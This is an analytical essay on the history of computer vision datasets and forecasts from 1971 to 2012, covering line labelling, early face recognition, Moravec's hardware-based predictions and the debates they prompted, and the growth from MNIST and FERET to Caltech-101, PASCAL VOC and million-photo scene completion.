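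In 1971 David Huffman and Max Clowes independently derived a set of rules from geometry alone. Each line in a drawing of flat-sided objects can have one of four meanings: a convex edge, a concave edge, or the edge of a surface that lies on one side of the line or the other and hides what is behind it. Where three lines meet in a fork, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, but only five are possible if the fork is a corner where three surfaces meet. Where two lines meet, six of the sixteen combinations are possible. A line must also have the same meaning at both ends, which rules out many of the remaining interpretations. Mackworth (1976), in *Model-Driven Interpretation in Intelligent Vision Systems*, considered this an important advance, partly because a program could now reject some drawings of impossible objects that SEE accepted. The list of possible corners was already complete for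 the objects it covered, so more photographs would not have improved it.

### Faces

Bledsoe turned from characters to faces in 1964, at Panoramic Research, a small company in Palo Alto, California. His system relied on an operator, who placed a photograph on an electronic tablet and marked points such as the pupils and the corners of the eyes. The computer calculated twenty distances from these points and looked for the stored face with the most similar set. Since people rarely hold their heads at the same angle in two photographs, the program first corrected for this, using a standard head based on measurements of only seven people.

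An operator could process about 40 photographs an hour. Later experiments at SRI used more than 2,000, which would take about 50 hours to mark at that speed. The computer had to store only the measurements from each photograph, so this collection could be larger than Highleyman's without exceeding the memory of computers at the time. The photographs served as references and tests, but the program did not learn from them which distances to measure.

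In his 1973 doctoral thesis at Kyoto University, Takeo Kanade replaced the operator with a program. He tested it on more than 800 photographs, many of them television-camera pictures of visitors to the 1970 World's Fair in Osaka. The program reduced each picture to a map of edges and searched for the top of the head, the sides of the face, the nose, mouth and chin, and then the eyes. If it could not find a feature, it repeated an earlier step with different settings. Kanade wrote the order of the search and the rules for each step himself, so he used most of the photographs to develop and test the program, not to train it.

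His identification test was much smaller. It used two photographs of each of 20 people, and the program correctly matched 15 of the 20 people. That score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 51% to 91%, so a test of this size could not have detected a moderate improvement in method.

These differences affect any plot of dataset size against time. For 1963, one could plot the handful of photographs that Roberts used, say three, or Highleyman's 1,800 characters, though only Highleyman's images were used for training. The second figure is nearly three orders of magnitude larger, which equals about 28 years of growth at Epoch's rate of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, even though the two projects date from the same period.

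### Why learning had a small part in early vision

Researchers did not have to wait for the idea of learning from images. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, began work in 1957 on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. A single unit of a perceptron multiplies each input *x* by an adjustable weight *w* and gives the output 1 if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … ≥ *t*

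where *t* is a fixed threshold, and 0 otherwise. In the most successful training procedure the weights changed only after a mistake. In its simplest form, the procedure adds the inputs to the weights if the output should have been 1, and subtracts them if it should have been 0. Nilsson reports that the mathematician H. David Block proved that this kind of correction will separate the training images perfectly whenever some setting of the weights can do so. The proof does not guarantee that such a setting exists, or that it will work on new images.

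Learning may have played a small role because researchers lacked adequate computers and data. Recht writes that Highleyman came to see his own project as a failure because he and Bell Labs realised that the computers of 1959 were not good enough. Rosenblatt preferred to build perceptrons as physical machines, in which small motors turned the dials that served as weights, and SRI built its networks in hardware because simulations were too slow. A Stanford group simulated networks on an IBM 1620, whose memory held at most 60,000 decimal digits, too few to store Highleyman's characters uncompressed, even without a network. Data was also scarce. Bledsoe suggested that good results on Highleyman's task might require 1,000 alphabets instead of 50, and the SRI group wanted hundreds or thousands of examples of each character.

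Another explanation is that many researchers thought learning was the wrong approach. Uhr and Vossler, in *A Pattern Recognition Program that Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts its Own Operators*, complained that the self-adjusting programs of the time could not accumulate experience well enough to succeed in interesting cases, though they responded by writing a better one. The researchers who worked on blocks had a more basic objection, which was that a perceptron only assigned an image to a category. They wanted a program to report which objects were present, where each one stood and what supported it. According to Mackworth, this insistence on an adequate description distinguished their field from earlier work on pattern recognition.

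The shortage of computers and data cannot be the whole explanation, because Selfridge and Neisser had already trained a useful program on 330 images. Papert's group could have collected a few hundred pictures of balls and bricks if they had thought it worthwhile. But a larger collection of photographs would have been difficult to manage, because 1,800 photographs at the resolution of Kirsch's scan take about seven megabytes, more than the IBM 350 disk drive could hold.

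The block researchers therefore probably chose their approach because they believed in descriptions, but the shortages would have made the alternative disappointing anyway. Even with 1,440 training images of flat, isolated characters, the best programs of the 1960s made about twice as many mistakes as people. Photographs of ordinary objects also vary in lighting, viewpoint and background, so a program would presumably have needed far more of them. Mackworth hoped in 1975 that methods developed for blocks would eventually extend to teddy bears, but those methods relied on finding flat faces and straight edges, which teddy bears lack.

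## 1974 to 1998: forecasting machine vision from the price of computing

In the mid-1970s Hans Moravec, a doctoral student at Stanford, was trying to make a vehicle steer around obstacles using a television camera. His program took several minutes to process each frame. According to *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), he often had to process tens of frames, which took hours, before he could tell whether a change had helped. Many of his better ideas would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower. He concluded that the computer's speed was the main limitation, and spent much of the next thirty years estimating when computers would be fast enough. His estimates were probably the first sustained attempt to predict AI from a hardware trend.

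Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared human vision with the PDP-10, then the usual computer in AI laboratories. He assumed that the eye takes in ten million-point images a second, and that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, to each image. The brain would then perform about 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for each operation, so it was too slow by a factor of about 1.6 million.

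The price of a transistor had fallen from $100 in 1951 to a twentieth of a cent in 1976. Moravec expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper in the next ten years, faster than the previous trend, because microprocessors were about to reach a mass market. He estimated that a million small computers at $1,000 each would match a human brain, so he expected the cost of matching one to fall from $1 billion to $1 million by 1986.

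In the mid-1980s a workstation of roughly that power still cost about $10,000. The price included a screen and other equipment, but these can't explain a ten-thousandfold difference. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of computing fell unusually slowly in the decade into which Moravec had extrapolated, by a factor of about eight.

### The retina calculation

Moravec later replaced this estimate with one based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation in full. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. Computing speed is measured here in MIPS, or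 millions of instructions per second:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000 MIPS

Moravec put the volume of the brain at 100,000 times that of the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

This is 100 trillion instructions a second. The weak step is the multiplication by 100,000 for the brain's size relative to the retina. *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full centimetre square, the brain would be only 30,000 times as large. By Moravec's neuron counts, 100 billion in the brain and 100 million in the retina, the ratio is only 1,000, which lowers the estimate to 1 million MIPS. Moravec preferred volume because evolution can fit two small neurons into the space of one large one, so he expected computation per unit of volume to be roughly constant.

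In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), by Robin Hanson and others, Anders Sandberg estimated the brain's computing power at 10 billion MIPS, based on the number of signals passing between groups of brain cells. Moravec calls his own figure a risky extrapolation in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*.

Moravec also checked the estimate for the brain against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's speed was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

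The estimates range from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, a factor of 10,000. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec believed in 1998, it grows by that factor in 13 years. At the rate for graphics processors since 2008, the same growth takes nearly 30 years.

Moravec also used the experience of thirty years of robot vision to estimate what each level of speed made possible:

| Speed | Visual task | Moravec's evidence |
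|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Tracking a white line or spot on a mottled background | Early robot vision |
| 10 MIPS | Following complex grey patches | Cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Following roads and other moderately unpredictable features | Long trips by Navlab, a self-driving vehicle |
| 1,000 MIPS | Rough awareness of surroundings in three dimensions | Stereo vision programs, including his own |
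| 10,000 MIPS | Finding three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that located parts in a bin |

The bin programs took about an hour at 10 MIPS and would take about four seconds at 10,000 MIPS. Moravec's list gives no error rates, so it doesn't specify how well a program must perform for a task to count as solved. It also stops at a computing speed four orders of magnitude below his estimate for the brain.

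### How the dates moved

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls how his expectations changed:

| Time of forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
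| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec moved his forecast date about 46 years later, mostly because he no longer assumed a large budget. His 1974 chart showed transistor prices falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, the hundredfold increase in his estimate of the brain's computing power adds ten years, and going from a project of about $3 billion to a $1,000 computer adds another 32.

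Moravec's recollection differs in places from what he published. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected $10 million supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to reach that speed by 2030. Critics can therefore cite different dates from the same forecast. According to the *Hans Moravec* page of the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that Moravec had predicted human-level AI by 2010, but the book gives that date for the supercomputer's hardware.

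### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec blamed AI's slow progress on shrinking budgets, which kept researchers' computers near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 while computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful.

A forecast from prices alone covers only one of the two quantities that matter:

computing per project = spending on its computer × computing per dollar

The fall in spending cancelled the gain in computing per dollar until about 1990, when a personal computer with 1 MIPS cost only $1,000. After that there was no reason to spend less, and further falls in the price of computing gave researchers faster machines. The power available to a typical AI program reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

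If spending rises, a forecast tied to a $1,000 machine will predict too late a date. Moravec saw little risk of this because he couldn't imagine anyone using a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when human workers were plentiful. Yet the same paper describes factory computers training a program once and copying the result into large numbers of robots. An expensive computer can pay for itself if its cost is spread over that many copies.

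### McCarthy's objection

Moravec's adviser at Stanford was John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. McCarthy believed that the field needed new ideas more than new machines, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level vision even on computers a billion times faster. He thought the computers of the day could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. He allowed that the shortest route might include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power.

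McCarthy also argued from Moravec's own numbers, by which fully processing one picture would take a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that if Moravec knew a brute-force method for vision, as he claimed, he should have been able to demonstrate it, even if it ran slowly.

Moravec kept the claim in his 1978 version, but added the account of his hours-long experiments with the vehicle. This is a partial answer, because a slow computer also limits how many ideas a researcher can try. In his 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he conceded that existing hardware might be enough for reasoning, but called this preposterous for sensing, since eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

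Judging by modern image networks, both men were partly right. Once trained, a network with a billion connections needs roughly two billion operations to interpret one picture, which would take about half an hour at 1 MIPS. A PDP-10 could not have held the network in memory, but a program could have read it from tape, though more slowly. McCarthy was therefore right that a computer of the 1970s could in principle run a good vision program. But training the same network on 1.2 million photographs takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or more than 20,000 years at 1 MIPS. Producing the program this way would have required much faster computers and a collection of photographs that nobody had at the time.

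### Whose computer sets the pace?

In March 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress in AI depended on the computing power available to the median researcher or to the best-equipped one. If it depended on the median, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it depended on the best-equipped, Moravec had to show that no AI researcher between 1960 and 1990 had much more than 1 MIPS, but Hanson thought some had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors.

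Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer. He had tried a Connection Machine in 1992 and got no more than about 40 MIPS out of it, when his desktop workstation already provided 20. He estimated that giving the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories to the remaining 1% would have put those laboratories about seven years ahead, but that the political reaction would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic this would still have been an improvement, since those laboratories would have had ten times the computing power.

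Moravec then sketched a model in which a field spends $100 million a year on computers and the cost of computing halves every year. If 1,000 researchers share the money, each starts with a 100-MIPS computer, and human-level AI arrives in year 20. If only ten share it, each has a hundred times the computing power and could have enough for human-level AI by year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could do the necessary trial and error. Hanson replied that the model needed to include how many trials AI required and how that number depended on the number of researchers and computers. Unless crowding made researchers less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

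Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had improved with computing power, but many researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed limited by it, and had worked instead on problems they thought depended on how much a program knew. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster computers would produce those terabytes. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, and that larger systems would need much more data gathering. He still thought computing power set the pace of progress under the conditions of the time.

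This concession weakens the forecast more than the dispute about supercomputers does, because Moravec had data on the price of computing over time but no comparable data on the collection of knowledge.

### Learning without a number

Moravec did expect programs to learn. At 1 MIPS, he wrote, carefully handmade programs worked best, but at 100 MIPS programs had so many settings that a learning program could adjust them better than a person. Programs for reading printed text followed this pattern. In the late 1980s they ran on 10-MIPS computers and used handmade detectors for parts of letters, while later ones learned unusual typefaces from examples. His most specific figure for training data was the hundreds of hours of speech that volunteers at Carnegie Mellon University, where he then worked, had recorded in return for pizza and ice cream.

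For future robots, he predicted that factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in each robot, would process "large training sets under careful human supervision". He did not say how many images these sets would contain, who would label them or what that would cost.

His other figures allow a guess at the number of training examples, but it isn't useful because it depends so heavily on the assumed size of the network. A factory computer a thousand times as powerful as his estimate for the brain would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. If the network had one connection for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, Epoch's formula for training compute gives about five billion examples, counting repeats. That happens to be about the size of LAION-5B, but the formula gives 500 billion for a network a hundred times smaller.

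### The forecasts in 2026

In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a supercomputer for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second, which *Mind Children* had not forecast until 2010. Foresight Institute's *hepp human equivalent processing power*, written before IBM completed its Roadrunner supercomputer in 2008, rates a $30 million Blue Gene above 100 trillion operations a second, the threshold set in 1998. At the time, a top personal computer reached about a thousandth of that speed.

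The date when a $1,000 machine became fast enough depends on which of Moravec's figures is used and whether the price is adjusted for inflation. According to Our World in Data, the best graphics processors of 2022 delivered slightly over 50 billion operations a second per dollar, so $1,000 bought about half of Moravec's 100 trillion. But $1,000 in 1998 is worth roughly $2,000 today, which would have bought the full 100 trillion. In the same data, $1,000 could buy the 10 trillion from his 1988 forecast by about 2017. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the 1988 forecast remarkably accurate, which seems fair for processing speed.

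These figures cover only the graphics processor, at its peak speed. Moravec measured general-purpose computers with ordinary test programs, and he told a commentator in 1998 that the advantage of specialised chips, including graphics hardware, might be fleeting. Without such chips, his threshold would still be far off. He also expected a brain-sized program to need 100 terabytes of memory. That much hard-disk space costs $5,000 at the 2026 price of five cents a gigabyte, and working memory is far more expensive.

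The results for vision are mixed. By 1998, programs had done the tasks on the first three lines of Moravec's list. In 2004 Seegrid, the robotics company he co-founded, was building vehicles that navigated by sight with about 1,000 MIPS, the computing power that the fourth line suggests. By 2020 a network could name the objects in ImageNet's original test photographs more accurately than some people, but his list didn't include that task.

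Moravec's predictions for robots were less accurate. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected that a thousandfold increase in computing over ten years would allow machines with the senses and movement of a reptile. In 1998 he predicted lizard-like robots for 2010, and in 2004 he compared the computing power of Seegrid's vehicles to that of a guppy. In questions written in 2026, Gwern still describes robots as physically incompetent and largely confined to factories, although language models write and program well. Moravec's boldest prediction, made in a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, was that by 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots.

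Some vision researchers now regard his main argument as proven. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) recalls spending months at Oxford designing specialised networks that a simpler system with far more pre-training compute overtook in early 2021. Albanie's experience is good evidence that scale beat handmade design, but it doesn't separate the effect of computing from that of data, because systems trained at that scale usually also learn from many more images.

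In a 2026 interview with New York magazine, Moravec said that his 1988 forecast was more or less on track, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026). Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026) reports that he also admitted he had wrongly expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people programmed for particular functions, and had not foreseen how quickly neural networks would develop such abilities from data. In 1998 he had told Sandberg that more specialised ways of learning seemed much better suited to robots than neural networks were.

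## 1985 to 2003: learning from thousands of digits and faces

Moravec expected programs to learn from large training sets, but he did not say where the images would come from. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, they came mostly from institutions that collected them for their own purposes. The US Postal Service scanned envelopes to sort the mail, the Census Bureau wanted machines to read handwritten forms, and security agencies wanted to match photographs to names.

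These images were also easy to label. Anyone can recognise the ten digits. For the handwriting collection behind MNIST, people copied printed characters into boxes on a form, so the label for each character was known before it was written. A portrait photographer can ask the sitter's name.

### The zip-code network

In 1989 Yann LeCun and six colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a neural network on digits from mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Contractors for the Postal Service had already found the zip code on each envelope and separated its digits. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) used 7,291 digits for training and 2,007 for testing, all reduced to 16 by 16 pixels.

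Rosenblatt's training procedure adjusted only one layer of weights. Backpropagation, which became popular after 1986, adjusts several layers by working backwards from the error in the output. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, by Denker, Gardner and colleagues, describes the same laboratory's previous system, which used hand-designed detectors in its first stages. The new network learned its own detectors and did slightly better.

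Training took 23 passes through the data, or three days on a Sun workstation. The network misclassified 10 of the training digits and 102, or about 5%, of the test digits. Excluding the 12.1% of test digits with the least confident classifications reduced the error on the rest to 1%.

The workstation ran at roughly 10 MIPS, so a 1-MIPS computer of the 1970s would have needed about a month to train the network. Using a shared machine for that long would have been extravagant but possible. Slow computers therefore don't fully explain why nobody had trained such a network earlier. Researchers also lacked a well-known method for training several layers, and few had thousands of labelled digits.

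### How sharing weights saves examples

In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel. A network that has learned to detect vertical strokes on the left of the image therefore needs other examples to learn to detect them on the right.

LeCun's network was convolutional. A unit in its first layer looked at a patch of only 5 by 5 pixels, and 64 units with the same 25 weights covered the whole image. Together they formed a feature map, a grid showing where one particular feature occurred. The first layer had 12 such maps, each for a different feature:

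connections = 12 maps × 64 units × 26 inputs = 19,968

parameters = 12 maps × 25 shared weights + 768 separate thresholds = 1,068

Each unit had its own threshold, counted as its 26th input, but the units of a detector shared the other 25 weights, so one training digit could correct the detector at 64 places at once. A second layer combined the features into more complex ones in the same way, and two ordinary layers then classified the digit. The network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 parameters. Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan had built a network with a similar layout around 1980, but did not train it by backpropagation. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, also shares weights across positions.

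LeCun's group later summarised the theory behind this design in a formula:

test error − training error ≈ *k*(*h*/*P*)ᵅ

Here *P* is the number of training images, *h* is the network's capacity (roughly, how much it could memorise), *k* is a constant, and α lies between 0.5 and 1. The gap depends only on the ratio of *h* to *P*, so a network with a tenth of the capacity needs a tenth of the images for the same gap.

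In the 1989 experiment, the convolutional network probably did better because its layout suited images, and not just because it had fewer parameters to learn. A fully connected network with hardly more parameters (10,690) misread 8.1% of the same test digits. It also misread more than ten times as many of the training digits as the convolutional network did.

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) describe a second network in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. It had only 2,578 parameters, almost three quarters fewer than the first. Its published error of 3.4% overstates the improvement, because the group had added printed digits to both the training and test sets. All the mistakes were on handwritten digits, so the error on those was about 4.6%, still no worse than the first network's.

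Le Cun and colleagues also found that about half of the mistakes came from digits badly separated from their neighbours, and another quarter from wrong labels. More training images of the same kind would have prevented few of these errors, so this benchmark had an error floor well above zero.

### MNIST

In NIST's original handwriting data, the training digits came from about 2,000 Census Bureau employees and the test digits from 500 high-school students, so a program could fail simply because students write differently. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Burges, Cortes and LeCun mixed the two groups, scaled and centred the digits, and divided them again to create MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

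MNIST is usually dated to a 1998 article, but Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, count twenty-five years of experiments on it, which would put its origin in 1994. They also traced its digits back to NIST's files and reconstructed another 50,000 test digits that the creators had prepared but never released. Error rates on these digits differed slightly from the published ones, but the ranking of methods stayed broadly the same.

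In 1998 LeCun's group compared many methods on the same 60,000 training images:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier (one layer of weights) | 12.0% |
| Nearest neighbours (copy the label of the most similar training images) | 5.0% |
| Fully connected network with 300 hidden units | 4.7% |
| Support vector machine, on straightened digits | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5, a convolutional network | 0.95% |
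| LeNet-5, with distorted copies added to the training set | 0.8% |

The worst method made about 13 times as many mistakes as the best method that used only the original images, so a forecaster who knew only the dataset size could have misjudged the error rate by a factor of ten.

The drop in error rate from 5% in 1989 to 0.95% in 1998 can't be attributed to eight times as much data alone, because the network and the test had also changed. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* points out that people can read practically every MNIST digit, whereas a noticeable share of the postal digits look illegible.

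A reconstruction of the 1989 network, published in 2022, comes closer to separating the effects of data and method. Trained on 7,291 MNIST digits, it had an error rate of 4.1%. Using 50,000 digits, about seven times as many, and more training passes cut the error rate by about a third, to 2.7%. Keeping the original number of digits but using training methods from the following three decades cut it by about three fifths, to 1.6%. Both changes together reduced it to 1.25%.

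Researchers in the 1990s had more digits available than they used. NIST's final collection held over 800,000 handwritten characters, and *EMNIST* (2017) notes that almost half were digits, more than six times as many as in MNIST's training set. Disks that could hold them all were cheap by then, so most researchers probably stayed with MNIST because it was the common benchmark.

### Faces

In 1993 the US Department of Defense began a programme called FERET (Face Recognition Technology) to help security, intelligence and law-enforcement staff identify people. By July 1996, photographers had taken 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people. Some people came back for another session, in a few cases more than a year later. The programme's managers gave researchers about a third of the sets of pictures and kept the rest for tests.

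The Department spent over $6.5 million on FERET, or about $460 per picture. The pictures alone cost less than that, because the money also paid for research and testing, but no university laboratory could have afforded many collections on this scale.

FERET had about 12 pictures per person, while MNIST had about 6,000 per digit. That was too few for a program to learn each face separately, so it had to learn how to compare two faces. In the final test, the best programs identified about 95% of people from a second picture taken moments after the first, but only about 60% when the second picture was usually taken on another day. This weakness showed up only because people had come back to be photographed again.

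Finding a face in a photograph is a different problem from identifying whose it is. A detector typically checks for a face in a small square window at every position and at many sizes. One photograph has tens of thousands of windows, nearly all without a face, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Training the detector therefore requires a great many examples of images without faces.

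Such examples take almost no work to label. If a person checks that a photograph contains no faces, every window in it is a correctly labelled negative example. In the 1990s Kanade, by then at Carnegie Mellon, and two colleagues got 146 million windows from 120 photographs of scenery. Paul Viola and Michael Jones used the same approach for a detector they published in 2001. Their training data included 4,916 hand-marked faces and 9,544 photographs without faces, which contained about 350 million windows.

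Viola and Jones didn't train on all 350 million. Their detector worked in stages, each of which discarded windows that were clearly not faces and passed on the rest:

1. They trained the first stage on the faces, their mirror images, and 10,000 random windows from the faceless photographs.
2. They ran the unfinished detector over the faceless photographs and collected up to 10,000 windows that it mistook for faces.
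3. They trained the next stage on the faces and these mistakes, and repeated the process until there were 38 stages.

The training program therefore spent its time on hard cases, such as patches of foliage that resembled eyes and a mouth. The detector rejected most windows in the first few stages, so it could process 15 small video frames a second on an ordinary PC. On a standard test it found roughly 90% of 507 faces, with fewer than 100 false alarms among 75 million windows.

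This dataset has 4,916 examples if one counts only marked faces, about 14,500 if one adds the photographs without faces, and 350 million if one counts every window. The last figure is about 70,000 times the first, but it greatly overstates how much information the dataset contains, because two windows one pixel apart are nearly identical.

### The typical dataset and the largest

Most vision researchers in the 1990s worked with far fewer images than MNIST contains. Bornschein, Galashov and colleagues (2022), in *NEVIS'22*, sampled up to 90 papers a year from computer-vision conferences and workshops between 1989 and 2021, and listed the public datasets for image classification that the papers used. These are the entries up to 2001:

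| Year | Dataset | Subject | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Magellan | Volcanoes on Venus | 102 |
| 1992 | Aberdeen | Faces | 468 |
| 1998 | Olivetti | Faces | 288 |
| 1998 | Brodatz | Textures | 672 |
| 1998 | LandSat | Satellite images | 3,764 |
| 2000 | COIL-20 | Objects | 973 |
| 2001 | MPEG-7 | Shapes | 943 |
| 2001 | COIL-100 | Objects | 6,120 |

The five sets from the 1990s have a median size of 468 images. The counts seem to leave out some images that Bornschein and colleagues reserved for evaluation, since MNIST appears elsewhere in their list with 51,000 images, but correcting for this would make little difference. LandSat, the largest of the five, also contains little data for its number of images, because each one measures only 3 by 3 pixels.

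Five datasets are a small sample for a decade. One of the dates is also doubtful, because the list pairs the Venus images with a paper from 2006. The list leaves out datasets that are no longer public, and companies that sold cheque-reading machines may have had much larger private collections.

Still, MNIST's training set was about 130 times the median size, a gap equal to 21 years of growth at Epoch's rate. MNIST didn't enter the sample until 2004, because a dataset can take years to spread from the group that made it to the rest of the field.

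### What researchers expected from more data

In the late 1990s, LeCun's group trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 handwritten digits. The test error fell with each increase, and they concluded that a still larger set would help. To check, they made 540,000 extra images by slightly stretching, squeezing and slanting the originals. Training on all 600,000 images lowered the error from 0.95% to 0.8%, or 15 fewer mistakes per 10,000 digits. The distorted copies added no new handwriting, so 540,000 new digits might have lowered the error further.

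They credited the period's progress to a combination of cheaper computers, larger databases and better learning methods. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues had also written that learning scaled up far better than one would have guessed from results on small artificial problems. A forecast extrapolated from those problems would have been too pessimistic.

But researchers could only act on this where they could get labels. No institution was labelling images of most objects, such as dogs or chairs, because there was no practical need for it comparable to sorting mail. To make COIL-100, researchers at Columbia University put 100 household objects on a turntable and photographed each one every five degrees, so that one label covered 72 images. A program trained on these could recognise a particular mug from any side, but only against a plain black background, and it could not learn what mugs have in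 common.

Viola and Jones didn't have to mark each negative example by hand, but that didn't solve the problem either, because somebody still had to mark the positive ones. At about 5,000 marked examples per category, a program that recognised a thousand kinds of object would have needed some five million.

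## 2004 to 2012: web photographs, paid labelling and the first millions

By the early 2000s researchers could use web search engines to find photographs of almost any object by keyword, so they no longer had to photograph objects themselves. In 2003 Fei-Fei Li, Rob Fergus and Pietro Perona at the California Institute of Technology used image search to build Caltech-101, a collection of 9,146 images in 101 categories, with the irrelevant results removed by hand. It had about 90 images per category, far fewer than the nearly 5,000 examples of faces that Viola and Jones had marked.

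### What was wrong with Caltech-101

Caltech-101 soon became the standard test for programs that recognise many kinds of object. In 2006 Ponce, Berg and colleagues explained in *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* that it was too easy because most objects sat in the centre of the picture, at about the same size and in a typical pose, with little behind them. Antonio Torralba of MIT demonstrated this by averaging all the pictures in each category. Many of the averages were still recognisable, but they would have been grey blurs if the objects had varied in position and pose.

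The best accuracy on Caltech-101 rose from 17% in 2004 to about 60% in 2006, although the dataset had not grown. The 2004 result was hardly better than the 16% achievable by comparing grey pixels directly. The three best methods of 2006 represented objects in completely different ways but scored nearly the same. Ponce and colleagues suspected that researchers had become better at borrowing statistical methods and tuning them to this dataset, and doubted that the gain showed a better understanding of how to recognise objects. A forecaster who extrapolated this rise in accuracy would have expected nearly perfect object recognition by 2008.

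PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition organised by a European research network from 2005 to 2012, used more realistic pictures. The first edition covered motorbikes, bicycles, cars and people, and had two sets of test images. The first set came from the same sources as the training images. Programs did clearly worse on the second, which came from new sources and was more varied.

An experiment on the 2005 pictures suggests why. Jianguo Zhang and colleagues removed the objects and gave a program only the backgrounds. On the first test set, the program could often identify the missing object, since cars usually appear on streets or in car parks. On the second, it did little better than chance for bicycles. More varied training pictures made the program more reliable, even without an increase in their number. It did better when trained on objects with shuffled backgrounds, such as a face in front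 of a car park, than on objects with no background.

The 2006 edition had 5,304 images, many of them from the photo-sharing site Flickr. People had to inspect each image and mark every object from ten categories, 9,507 objects in all. Half of the images were for training programs and checking their settings, and the other half were for testing. The last edition, in 2012, had 20 categories and 11,530 images for training and checking, about 5,700 of them for training alone. From 2006 to 2012 this part of the dataset grew by about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, the same rate as Epoch later estimated for notable models. Collections that needed less work per image grew much faster.

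### Filling holes with a million photographs

In 2007 James Hays and Alexei Efros at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that could remove a garbage truck from a holiday photograph and fill the hole with something plausible. The program, described in *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs* (Hays and Efros, 2008), took the missing part from other people's photographs. Earlier programs copied texture from elsewhere in the same picture, which fails if, for example, the whole sky is missing.

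Their program first divides a picture into a four-by-four grid and measures the strength of the edges in each cell, in six directions and at five scales. It adds some rough colour information to the resulting 480 numbers, compares this summary with those of all the photographs in the collection, and keeps the 200 most similar scenes. In each of these it looks for a region that matches the surroundings of the hole, copies the region in along the least noticeable seam, and blends the colours. The user chooses from the 20 best results.

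The results were very discouraging with a collection of ten thousand photographs and dramatically better with one million. Because the program does not recognise objects, its matches are reliable only when the summaries of two scenes are very close, and a small collection rarely contains such a match. A group in Leiden that wrote its own version also found ten thousand images too few, according to LIACS's *Scene Completion*.

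Hays and Efros's formal test compared their new program with an earlier method. Twenty people looked at 51 pictures each and judged whether they were real. They accepted 37% of the new program's pictures, 10% of the earlier method's, and 87% of genuine photographs. Hays and Efros did not measure how much better the larger collection was, so their experiment gives no learning curve to extrapolate, but it is good evidence that a method can fail at one dataset size and work at another.

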